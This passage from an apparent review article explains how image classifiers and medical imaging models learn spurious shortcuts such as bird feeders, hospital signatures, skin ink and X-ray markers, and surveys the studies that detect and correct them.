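The network had a different shortcut, which the researchers had created themselves. It accepted only square images, so they had filled the margins by repeating the border pixels. Aeroplane photographs mostly end in blue sky, so their margins became smooth blue bands, which the network used as evidence for "aeroplane". The researchers missed this when they inspected heatmaps by eye and found it only with a program that groups similar heatmaps. They then confirmed that a different kind of padding strongly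 changed the network's output.

### A search through all 1,000 classes

ImageNet has too many images for anyone to check a heatmap for each. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues reduced the human work to about 45 seconds per class. They looked only for harmful spurious features, which can make a network predict a class when its object is absent. A feeder that only makes a network more confident about a real hummingbird would not count.

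The method starts from the last layer of a ResNet50, which receives the image as 2,048 numbers. To score a class, this layer multiplies each number by a weight for that class, then adds the products and a constant. The total is the class's *logit*, the raw score that the network later converts to a probability.

The researchers applied principal component analysis to these products, one class at a time. This technique finds the directions along which a class's training pictures differ most from one another. If some of the pictures share a feature, such as a feeder, that feature may get a component of its own. The logit of class k for a picture x then splits into separate contributions:

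f_k(x) = c_k + Σ α_l(x)

Here c_k is a constant for the class, and α_l(x) is the amount component l adds to or subtracts from the score. This amount depends on how far the image lies from the class average in that component's direction.

To find out what a component responds to, the researchers started with a plain grey image and changed its pixels, within a fixed limit, to make α_l as large as possible. In an ordinary network this produces meaningless noise, so they used one trained to resist adversarial examples, which often produces images that look like real things. For one hummingbird component, the image showed a feeder but no bird. For each class, they took the 128 components with the most variation and kept the ten whose generated images the network assigned to that class with the highest confidence.

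A machine-learning researcher then judged each of the ten components from its generated image, the five training pictures with the highest α_l, and heatmaps. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, all five pictures contained that thing, and the heatmaps were brightest away from the object. Labelling all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours and produced 337 spurious components. A second person checked these and agreed on 322, which came from 233 classes.

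### Feeders without hummingbirds

A feeder is visible in 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training pictures, or about 200 of roughly 1,300, and another 15% show part of one. In the training set, these feeders appear only in hummingbird pictures, so treating a feeder as proof of a hummingbird doesn't increase a network's training error. The test set doesn't reveal the mistake either, because ImageNet has no class for feeders.

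To confirm the mistake, Neuhaus and colleagues ranked the nine million photographs in OpenImages by the value of the feeder component and looked for ones without a hummingbird. They added some from Flickr because OpenImages has few pictures of feeders. The robust network and three ordinary ones all labelled these feeder pictures "hummingbird", including two that showed bees on a feeder, although "bee" is an ImageNet class. The networks also labelled graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". The four networks differ in design and training but make the same mistakes, which suggests that the training pictures are the main cause.

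A feature can also be shared by two classes. Jets of water appear in pictures of both fountains and fireboats, but more often with fireboats, so networks label many fountains "fireboat". An ordinary test can detect this error because the test set includes pictures of fountains.

These photographs are complete and unedited, so blank pixels and mask leakage can't explain the results, though they might explain those of Carter and colleagues. The results show that a feeder can be enough for a model to predict "hummingbird" for a normal picture.

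The photographs don't show how often a feeder causes the error, because the researchers selected pictures on which networks fail. For a fairer estimate, they collected ten pictures for each of three features without checking any network's predictions. The robust network labelled six of the ten feeders "hummingbird", eight of the ten canal scenes "gondola" and seven of the ten American flags "flagpole". The error is clearly not rare, although thirty pictures is a very small sample and this network is much less accurate than ordinary ones.

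### What larger training sets change

The researchers turned their photographs into a test set, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 pictures for each of 100 features. They included a picture only if at least two of the four networks made the mistake on it. The test set covers fewer than a third of the 322 features, so the evidence for many of the others is mainly the labellers' judgement.

Each class is scored by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that the network gives the class a higher probability for a randomly chosen real picture of it from ImageNet's validation set than for a randomly chosen picture that shows only the spurious feature. A perfect score is 1, and 0.5 means that the network separates the two kinds of picture no better than chance. The table gives the average AUC over the 100 classes, before and after a correction called SpuFix.

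| Network | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC | Mean AUC with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 81.2% | 0.851 | 0.860 |
| ResNet101 | ImageNet | 82.8% | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| VOLO-D5 (transformer) | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
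| ConvNeXt-L | LAION-2B, then ImageNet | 87.8% | 0.879 | 0.884 |

More accurate networks tend to score higher on Spurious ImageNet, but there are clear exceptions. For example, ResNet101 is more accurate than ResNet50 but scores much lower.

Training on a larger dataset first helps. ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, raised ConvNeXt-L's score from 0.803 to 0.910. LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images, raised it less. One likely reason is that ImageNet-21k has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so a network trained on it has to learn to distinguish a feeder from a hummingbird. The ImageNet-21k version of ConvNeXt-L scored 0.943 before the final training on ordinary ImageNet, which lowered its score to 0.910. Most designs also lost some of the benefit during this final training, but two Swin transformers improved,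 from 0.808 to 0.877 and from 0.820 to 0.898.

A high AUC can hide a serious problem because it only compares probabilities. For the class "quill", where the spurious feature is handwriting, the ImageNet-21k version of ConvNeXt-L had an AUC of 0.93 because it was less confident about pictures of handwriting than about real quills. It still labelled more than 70% of the handwriting pictures "quill". The model did worse on "puck", with an AUC of 0.69, and labelled all 75 pictures of the spurious feature "puck". The puck is tiny or out of sight in ImageNet's photographs, and Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network learned only players and the edge of the rink, not what a puck looks like.

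### Subtracting the feeder from the score

SpuFix uses the same split of the logit to remove a spurious feature without retraining. If S_k is the set of components that the labellers marked as spurious for class k, the corrected score is

f_k^SpuFix(x) = f_k(x) − Σ max(α_l(x), 0), summed over the components l in S_k

Suppose a picture of a bee on a feeder has a logit of 9 for "hummingbird" and 7 for "bee", and the feeder component contributes 4 of the 9. SpuFix removes that contribution, which lowers the "hummingbird" logit to 5, so the network predicts "bee". For a picture of a hummingbird at a feeder, the bird's contributions stay in the logit. Negative contributions also stay, because they don't push the network towards the class.

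To correct a different network, the researchers use the class's training images again to find the direction in the new network's last-layer features that varies most closely with α_l. They then subtract that direction's positive contribution. The method needs no new labels.

SpuFix helped the robust network most, raising its AUC for "flagpole" from 0.279 to 0.819. The starting value is worse than chance, so the network usually gave flags without a pole a higher "flagpole" probability than it gave real flagpoles. Its ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points, but some of that loss may be harmless because in classes such as "puck" the cropped test image often doesn't contain the object. Most other networks lost at most 0.1 points, but they also gained much less.

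The same values α_l determined both the correction and the choice of test photographs, which could favour SpuFix. The 30 pictures that the researchers had collected without using any network partly address this concern. With SpuFix, the number of feeders that the robust network labelled "hummingbird" fell from six to three, the number of canal scenes labelled "gondola" fell from eight to four, and the number of flags labelled "flagpole" fell from seven to zero.

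### Adding noise to the water around a duck

A photograph that shows only the feature tests whether the feature is enough for a network to predict the class. To test how much the network depends on the feature when the object is also visible, researchers can damage that part of the picture, as Singla and Feizi (2021) did in *Salient ImageNet* with the help of online workers.

They also started from a robust ResNet-50, but examined single neurons in its last layer instead of combinations. For each of 232 classes, they took the five neurons that contributed most to the class score on average. Five workers looked at the pictures that most activated each neuron, along with heatmaps, and decided whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, 160 of the 1,160 neurons were spurious for their class, affecting 93 classes. All five neurons were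 spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt". The 232 classes included the easiest and hardest for networks to classify, so the share of affected classes may not hold for ImageNet as a whole.

Singla and Feizi then used each neuron's heatmap as a mask on the 65 training pictures of the class that activated it most. In a second survey, workers agreed for 152 of the 160 spurious neurons that the mask picked out the same thing in the most and least activating of these pictures. The finished dataset has 52,521 pictures with masks. To test a network, one adds random noise to the masked region:

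x + σ(z ⊙ m)

Here z is the noise, m is the mask and σ sets the strength. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of pictures of drakes (male ducks). Its accuracy fell by at least 41.5 points when noise was added to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, but by at most 4.6 points when noise was added to any of the bird's own regions, such as its head. Across all classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on the objects.

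The drake result is strong evidence that the surroundings matter, but part of the drop could come from the noise itself, which, like blanked-out pixels, may push a network towards another class.

The method can't find features without a location in the picture, such as the gender of the person shown, and it misses features outside the top five neurons. For "hummingbird", the top five neurons respond to similar pictures, and none isolates the feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues report that a later version covers all of ImageNet and lists 630 spurious features in 357 classes. That is nearly twice their own count, partly because it includes features that aren't harmful by their definition. Yet it lists no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, so neither list is close to complete.

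### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested the whole background at once. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures of either the same class or a random class.

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly classified 96.2% of the original pictures, 82.3% of those given a background from another picture of the same class, and 76.3% of those given a random background. The difference between the last two figures, 6.0 points, is the fair measure of the network's reliance on backgrounds, because both sets of pictures have the same rough edges from cutting and pasting. Editing alone lowered accuracy by about 14 points, more than twice the drop from misleading backgrounds. The difference ranged from 6.0 to 13.6 points for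 the five ImageNet networks in the study, and from 12.6 to 22.0 points for five networks trained only on the study's nine classes.

Backgrounds alone also carry a lot of information. Networks trained on pictures with the object removed reached 40% to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. A little of this accuracy may come from the size of the hole where the object was, since a network trained only on cut-out objects scored about 23% on these pictures.

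Xiao and colleagues also report that 35% of pictures require the background, meaning that a network classified the original correctly but misclassified the version with a random background. Some of these errors come from the damage done by cutting and pasting, so 35% is probably too high. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that could make a network predict the background's class. This is a worst case, since they could pick the most misleading background for each object.

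Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at classifying backgrounds alone, but misleading backgrounds hurt their accuracy less. A network can therefore get better at using context without depending on it more. Training on images with random backgrounds almost eliminated the accuracy loss from misleading backgrounds, but somewhat reduced accuracy on the original images.

Background swapping doesn't show which part of the scene affects the prediction. Its nine classes are also too broad to capture many of the errors in Spurious ImageNet. If a network mistakes one kind of bird for another because of the surrounding twigs, its answer still counts as correct, since both are labeled "bird".

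### Removing one patch from a transformer

Jain and colleagues found that leaving patches, also called tokens, out of a vision transformer's input largely avoids the misleading effect of blank areas. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues used this method to search ImageNet's validation set in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025).

The transformer in their study, ViT-B/16, divides each picture into 196 tokens. The researchers removed one token at a time and recorded how far the confidence in the correct class fell. They then compared the tokens inside the box that people had drawn around the object with those outside it:

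M-TSI = (largest fall from a token outside the box) / (largest fall from a token inside the box)

A value above 1 means the most influential token lies outside the object's box. A second index uses averages instead of maximums, but the researchers found it less sensitive. They left out 11,221 images in which the box covered nearly the whole image.

They applied this to three copies of ViT-B/16 that were trained differently. On the 26,317 pictures that all three classified correctly, the average M-TSI was 0.64 for the copy trained with labels in the usual way, 0.68 for one that had first learned to fill in missing parts of pictures (MAE), and 0.35 for one that had first learned without labels (DINO). Models with the same design can therefore depend on the surroundings to very different degrees.

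For all three copies, "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" had the highest values among correctly classified pictures, averaging between 2.6 and 5.0. "Space bar" and "puck" were also among the worst cases in the two earlier searches of ImageNet, although those used different networks and methods. The objects are tiny, and the rest of the picture nearly always reveals the class. The method also found pictures in which the most influential tokens lay on a watermark.

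Kang and colleagues report that misclassified images have higher values, and conclude that models often rely on unintended cues when they make errors. Their figures only partly support this, because for the copies trained with labels and with MAE, the difference comes from images with small objects. When the object's box covered more than 80 tokens, misclassified images had lower values than correctly classified ones.

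The index is a ratio, so it doesn't show whether a token changes the prediction. In the copy trained with labels, removing the most influential token lowered confidence by only 0.06 on average, and removing the top 20 lowered it by 0.20. Removing one token at a time can also miss a feature that spans several tokens, because the remaining ones may be enough to support the prediction. A token outside the box isn't always spurious. In the class "rapeseed", for example, some boxes cover a few plants and others a whole field.

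### Traces of the camera

All these searches need a person to recognise the feature or a box around the object. Neither helps with an invisible signal spread over the whole picture, such as the traces left by a camera or by file compression. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for such signals in 47 encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use.

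The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from those numbers how a picture had been processed and which company made the camera. With some encoders trained on images and text, it identified the level of JPEG compression, the sharpening and the resizing more than 80% of the time. For the camera test, the researchers hid 95% of each picture so that its content would reveal little. The classifier still identified the right manufacturer out of nine more than 20% of the time with every image-text encoder, and more than 30% of the time with some, compared with 11% for guessing.

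Ramos and colleagues separately tested whether a readable trace also affects an encoder's answers. They photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Each encoder received one photograph and had to find its partner among other pictures. Some encoders were almost perfect when the other pictures came from the partner's type of camera. When the other pictures came from the first photograph's type of camera, the success rate could fall below 85%, because the encoders sometimes matched the camera instead of the scene.

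*Invisible Shortcuts*, a follow-up by the same group (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), traces this to the training data. In a large web collection, pictures about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. In ImageNet, JPEG settings are weakly linked to the classes, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link). The value for ImageNet-21k is 0.067.

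To test whether such links cause the sensitivity, the researchers assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class and recompressed the training pictures. They varied the share of pictures that got their class's setting and trained a ResNet50 on each version. As the link grew stronger, accuracy fell on the original test pictures but rose on test pictures compressed by the same rule. When every training picture had its class's setting, the network's internal features for two example classes were almost completely mixed and grouped by JPEG setting instead. The network relied on compression much as the cows-and-camels rule relies on background, although people can't see the compression differences.

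For networks trained on the real ImageNet, the effect is much milder. Stojnić and colleagues measured it by comparing accuracy when a test picture had the same compression as the pictures of its own class and when it had the same compression as those of all the other classes. That arrangement is extreme, and when Ramos and colleagues assigned the compression settings at random, accuracy was usually only slightly below normal. Camera and compression traces therefore probably change few predictions on a well-mixed collection, and matter most when one source supplies most of the pictures of a class.

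Networks trained on ImageNet-21k were more sensitive to compression and camera traces than those trained on ordinary ImageNet, although the larger dataset had made networks less dependent on feeders and flags. Extra labels can teach a network to tell a feeder from a bird, but they don't remove a link between classes and file formats. Randomly altering colours, blurring pictures and turning some grey during training made a ResNet50 much less sensitive to both kinds of trace. It also raised the network's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, from 26.4% to 30.0%.

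## What went wrong in medical imaging?

In many medical datasets, most images of a disease come from one source. Hospitals also differ in their scanners, staff habits and the share of their patients who are ill, so a network can predict disease fairly well just by recognising the hospital. Researchers have found shortcuts in models for X-rays, skin photographs and tissue slides. There is much less evidence about how these shortcuts have affected patients.

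### Pneumonia and the hospital's signature

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays drawn from a collection of 158,323 from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana.

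One of these networks was trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH. Its AUC (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources and 0.815 on the Indiana X-rays.

The researchers suspected that the network was using the hospital as a clue. They trained another network to identify the source of an X-ray, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. But the token wasn't necessary, because the network could identify the source with at least 95% confidence from most regions of an NIH X-ray.

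In this dataset, the source of an X-ray is a strong predictor of pneumonia. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases in the two training collections, but only 20% of the other X-rays. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient has an AUC of 0.861.

The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 is misleading because the 0.931 combined some skill at finding pneumonia with near-perfect skill at telling the hospitals apart. Knowing the hospital system doesn't help when all the patients come from the same one, so the network's AUC was lower within each source: 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among NIH patients. The network therefore did about as well in Indiana as it did within either of its training sources.

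To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each source. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the sources changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, same two sources | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
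| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on the usual test and the worse it did on the Indiana data. But the Indiana data had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the margins of error are wide. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the shortcut inflates test scores than that it makes a network worse at other hospitals.

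Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether a portable X-ray was taken on the wards or in the emergency department for all 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

Some shortcuts work at every hospital. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a drain, which is visible on later X-rays. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network for detecting pneumothorax that had an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. Patients with drains have already been diagnosed, so the network did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. A test at a second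 hospital could easily miss this problem, because doctors there use drains too.

### Ink and rulers beside skin lesions

Dermatologists sometimes mark a suspicious spot with violet ink before surgery. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested whether the ink affects a melanoma classifier trained on more than 120,000 images and approved for sale in Europe. The researchers photographed the same 130 lesions, 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, with and without ink. They also cropped the marked pictures to remove the ink.

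| Pictures | Melanomas detected | Harmless moles flagged as melanoma | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| With ink, then cropped | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

This evidence is unusually clean because the researchers compared the same lesions with and without ink that they had added themselves. Ink more than tripled the false alarms. Cropping the images brought false alarms below the level seen without ink, so the skin around a mole may have been misleading the classifier even without ink, or the closer view may have helped. The researchers suggest that ink was more common in the melanoma pictures used for training, but they did not test that.

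The ruler story that opens Carter and colleagues' paper has weaker support than the ink finding, because they took it from a 2017 news article rather than a controlled comparison. A ruler could still work as a shortcut for the same reason as ink, since dermatologists tend to measure the spots that already worry them.

### COVID-19 detectors and the corners of the X-ray

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a detector from similar data (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020). Their 408 positive X-rays came from a public collection of images taken from scientific papers and elsewhere online, and their 112,120 negative ones came from the NIH. Any systematic difference between the two sources was therefore also a difference between positive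 and negative X-rays.

The detector did very well on held-out X-rays from these sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. The researchers then trained a detector on the Spanish data, in which the positive and negative X-rays came from the same region, and this detector also did poorly on the other dataset. Simpler models had the same problem, as did models tested with stricter labels, which counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

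Saliency maps highlighted the left-right markers, the image edges and the shoulders, as well as the lungs. To test whether these regions affected the predictions, DeGrave and colleagues edited the X-rays. They swapped the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray, which multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray by about a million and divided the odds for the positive one by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four raised the negative X-ray's score more than the marker did. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray up to the top corners, where shoulders usually appear in positive X-rays, multiplied the odds by about 700.

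DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from real signs of disease. Half of the performance disappeared on the external X-rays, and some of the rest could come from shortcuts that work in both datasets, such as the patient's position. Their inference is reasonable, but the edits do not measure how much each cue contributed. The researchers also trained a network to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones, and it changed the lungs as well as the markers, so the data contained real signs that a detector could learn.

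How a dataset is assembled also matters. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* searched four COVID-19 collections for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative X-rays. It found both in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, and neither in the other three, which medical professionals had curated. Those three could still contain other shortcuts, since the search covered only these two.

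*Mask of Truth* masked parts of medical images and found clear signs that chest X-ray networks used irrelevant regions. The accuracy scores showed no such signs for glaucoma, an eye disease. However, a network can use the right part of the eye but the wrong feature within it, and masking everything else would not reveal this.

### Knees, beer and refried beans

In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling chose a task with no plausible medical basis and trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The X-rays came from a national study of arthritis. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that there were more than 25,000 of them.

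Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Neither is high enough for a useful test, and 0.63 is not far above chance. But a medical researcher who got 0.73 for a plausible trait might well report it as a discovery.

Hill and his colleagues attribute the results to differences between clinics and X-ray machines, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. People in different places eat and drink differently, so a network that recognises the clinic has some information about its patients' diets. Hill said that a network could even learn the year of an X-ray, and that when the team blocked one clue, the network used another. The team's attempts to remove the clues were only marginally successful.

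Sex and age could also contribute, since they affect both bones and drinking habits. The network would then be using real information about the patient, but it still would not be detecting an effect of drinking beer on the knee.

### Age, race and sex

Networks can predict a patient's age, sex and self-reported race from a chest X-ray far better than radiologists. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues asked whether disease classifiers use this information as a shortcut, and whether that leads to more errors for some groups than others. They trained 3,456 models on X-rays from a Boston hospital, varying the disease, the training method and the settings.

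They measured how much demographic information each model had encoded and how often it missed disease in different groups. To measure the encoding, they trained a simple classifier to predict age, race or sex from the model's internal features, much as in the tests for camera traces. The better the classifier did, the more demographic information the model had encoded. The rates of missed disease for patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100 differed by as much as 30 percentage points.

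Models that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models that predicted whether an X-ray was free of disease, and 0.59 for sex in models that detected pneumothorax. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation doesn't prove that a model uses what it encodes. They got better evidence by changing how the models were trained. Methods that discourage the use of group information, or that put more weight on the group with the worst results, closed much of the gap with little loss of overall accuracy.

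Fairness at the first hospital often failed to carry over to others. The researchers tested the models on X-rays from five other collections, in 16 combinations of disease and demographic trait. In five combinations, the models with the smallest gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the gaps in the two places were only weakly related. The reason is partly arithmetic:

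new gap = old gap + (change in group A's error rate − change in group B's error rate)

A model with similar error rates for two groups at one hospital will have a gap between them at another if its error rate rises more for one group than the other. A model trained on X-rays from Stanford missed disease about equally often in women and men there. On X-rays from Boston, its rate of missed disease rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, producing a gap of 3.2 points.

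A developer with data from only one hospital can't calculate those changes in advance, so Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing a model using only its results on the original data. Across 42 combinations of dataset, disease and trait, choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller gaps on other data than choosing the one with the smallest gap on the original data. This fits the idea that demographic shortcuts, like hospital markers, are unreliable when the data change.

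Removing demographic information has drawbacks, however. Models with smaller error gaps between groups often had larger differences in calibration, so the same predicted risk could correspond to different actual risks in different groups. Sex and age can also be medically relevant. Sex affects the risk of breast cancer, for example, so a model that ignored it could be less accurate.

### Hospital signatures in foundation models

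Many newer medical systems start from a foundation model, a large network that learns general features from a huge collection of images, usually without diagnostic labels. Developers then train a small classifier on those features. One might hope that training on tissue images from many hospitals would teach the foundation model to ignore differences between the hospitals.

Pathology is a hard test of this hope. Laboratories stain thin slices of tissue so that cells show up under a microscope, and the colours vary with the laboratory's chemicals, procedures and scanner. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, studied ten foundation models with 2,000 small images of five cancer types from five medical centres. For each image, they found the 50 others with the most similar features and calculated

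robustness index = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

An index below 1 means the model groups images more by hospital than by disease. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. A simple classifier using features from another model, Phikon-v2, identified the correct hospital 99.3% of the time and the correct cancer type 83% of the time.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a hospital's signature can be present in the features without affecting a diagnosis. But de Jong and colleagues also examined the mistakes of a classifier that labels an image by its nearest neighbours. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest neighbours that led to a wrong answer came from the same centre as the misclassified image, compared with the roughly 20% expected if the centre made no difference.

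Later models have improved, but the hospital signature is still there. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, compared 20 of them on 20,400 images of tumour and normal tissue. For each image, they measured the distance to the nearest image of the same tissue type from another hospital and to the nearest image of the other tissue type from the same hospital. They turned the difference into a margin between −1 and 1, which is positive if the image with matching tissue is closer and negative if the image from the same hospital is closer.

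| Model | Accuracy, tumour or normal | Accuracy, hospital | Median margin | Images with a margin of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3% | 92.7% | 0.19 | 9.2% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Hibou-B | 97.3% | 99.9% | −0.09 | 73.7% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | −0.44 | 99.3% |
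| DINOv2-B (ordinary photographs) | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.05 | 34.5% |

The problem is almost impossible to detect from tumour accuracy. Hibou-L detects tumours nearly as well as Virchow2, even though the hospital matters more than the tissue for almost every image. DINOv2-B, which was trained on ordinary photographs, has a higher median margin than 11 of the 20 pathology models. It is worse at finding tumours, but training on tissue evidently taught many of the pathology models a lot about hospitals too. Grisi and colleagues also found that models with higher margins lost less accuracy when the researchers gave a classifier a shortcut to learn.

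More training data seems to make models more robust. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a study in which Kömen and colleagues examined 20 models and found a correlation of 0.69 between training set size and robustness. No model was fully robust, and correcting both the stain colours and the features did not eliminate the drops in accuracy between hospitals.

Scale has reduced the problem but not removed it, and making the network itself larger is a less reliable remedy. Hibou-L, the larger version of Hibou-B, has a much worse margin. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) found that twelve pathology foundation models were more robust to altered images and unfamiliar data than older convolutional networks, but mid-sized models did as well as larger ones or better.

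Hospital information may be easier to separate from disease information than these results suggest. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes an experiment that filtered hospital information out of UNI's features. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961.

The evidence for shortcuts is less clear in X-ray foundation models. Pedersen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the features of MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical text. For pneumothorax, the AUC was 0.840 on X-rays with drains and 0.812 on those without, a much smaller gap than in the older network. The researchers still see signs of a drain shortcut, because the classifiers' confidence rose in the last layers of the network, as it had in earlier experiments with artificial local shortcuts. But real disease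 could also raise confidence there, and three of the five images the researchers inspected by eye were wrongly labelled "no drain".

*RoentMod* used an image generator to add one disease to normal chest X-rays. Existing X-ray models, including foundation models, then often gave higher scores for other diseases too. The models may have learned that some diseases tend to occur together, although the generator could also have added more than the intended disease.

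### From research models to patients

There is little evidence that shortcuts have harmed patients. None of the experiments above tracked whether a shortcut changed patients' treatment. Zech, DeGrave, Hill and their colleagues built their networks for research, and the pathology studies mostly tested features and simple classifiers, not complete diagnostic systems.

The ink experiment comes closest to clinical use because it tested an approved product. Its 41 extra false alarms could have led to unnecessary biopsies if doctors had acted on them. But the classifier caught every melanoma in the inked pictures, and a dermatologist can see the ink and discount the result.

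Many COVID-19 detectors may never have been used enough to do much harm. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review from about a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable models, and it names shortcut learning as a major reason. This is better evidence of wasted research than of wrong diagnoses, though some hospitals may still have used a flawed detector.

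This kind of harm would also be hard to notice. If a classifier misses a collapsed lung because there is no drain in the picture, hospital staff see one missed diagnosis and have no reason to connect it to drains. To find the pattern, they would need to record the classifier's errors and sort them by presence of a drain, scanner or patient group. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration relied on developers' own assessments and did not require tests on outside data. They called for monitoring after a model enters use.

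## Do models that combine vision and language still take shortcuts?

Models trained on both images and text still take shortcuts, though often different ones from networks trained on ImageNet. Most of the image-text training data comes from the web, where bird feeders also appear without birds. But web photographs have their own typical backgrounds, and a model given a question about a picture can sometimes answer from the question alone.

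### How the models connect pictures and words

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, has two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. Training on 400 million pictures with captions adjusts both networks until each picture's numbers are closer to those of its own caption than to those of other captions. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a flamingo", and picks the caption whose numbers are closest to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no extra training on those classes.

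Later models, such as LLaVA, attach an image network like CLIP's to a large language model. A small connecting network converts the image network's output into a form the language model can process together with a question, and the language model then writes an answer.

Web data could weaken old shortcuts because a picture of an empty feeder captioned "bird feeder" counts against the rule that feeders mean hummingbirds. It could also introduce new ones, since most photographs of polar bears show snow and training rewards CLIP for using anything in a picture that helps match it to its caption. Subjects in web collections also correlate with the cameras used to photograph them, and image-text encoders retain some traces of the camera.

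In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) proved for a simplified model that CLIP's training method learns a spurious feature if the feature is prominent and strongly correlated with the captions. They also fine-tuned real CLIP models on nine classes of objects, each shown on its own background colour 80% of the time. These models were no more robust to a change of colours than networks fine-tuned with ordinary labels, even when the captions named the background colour.

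### Polar bears on grass

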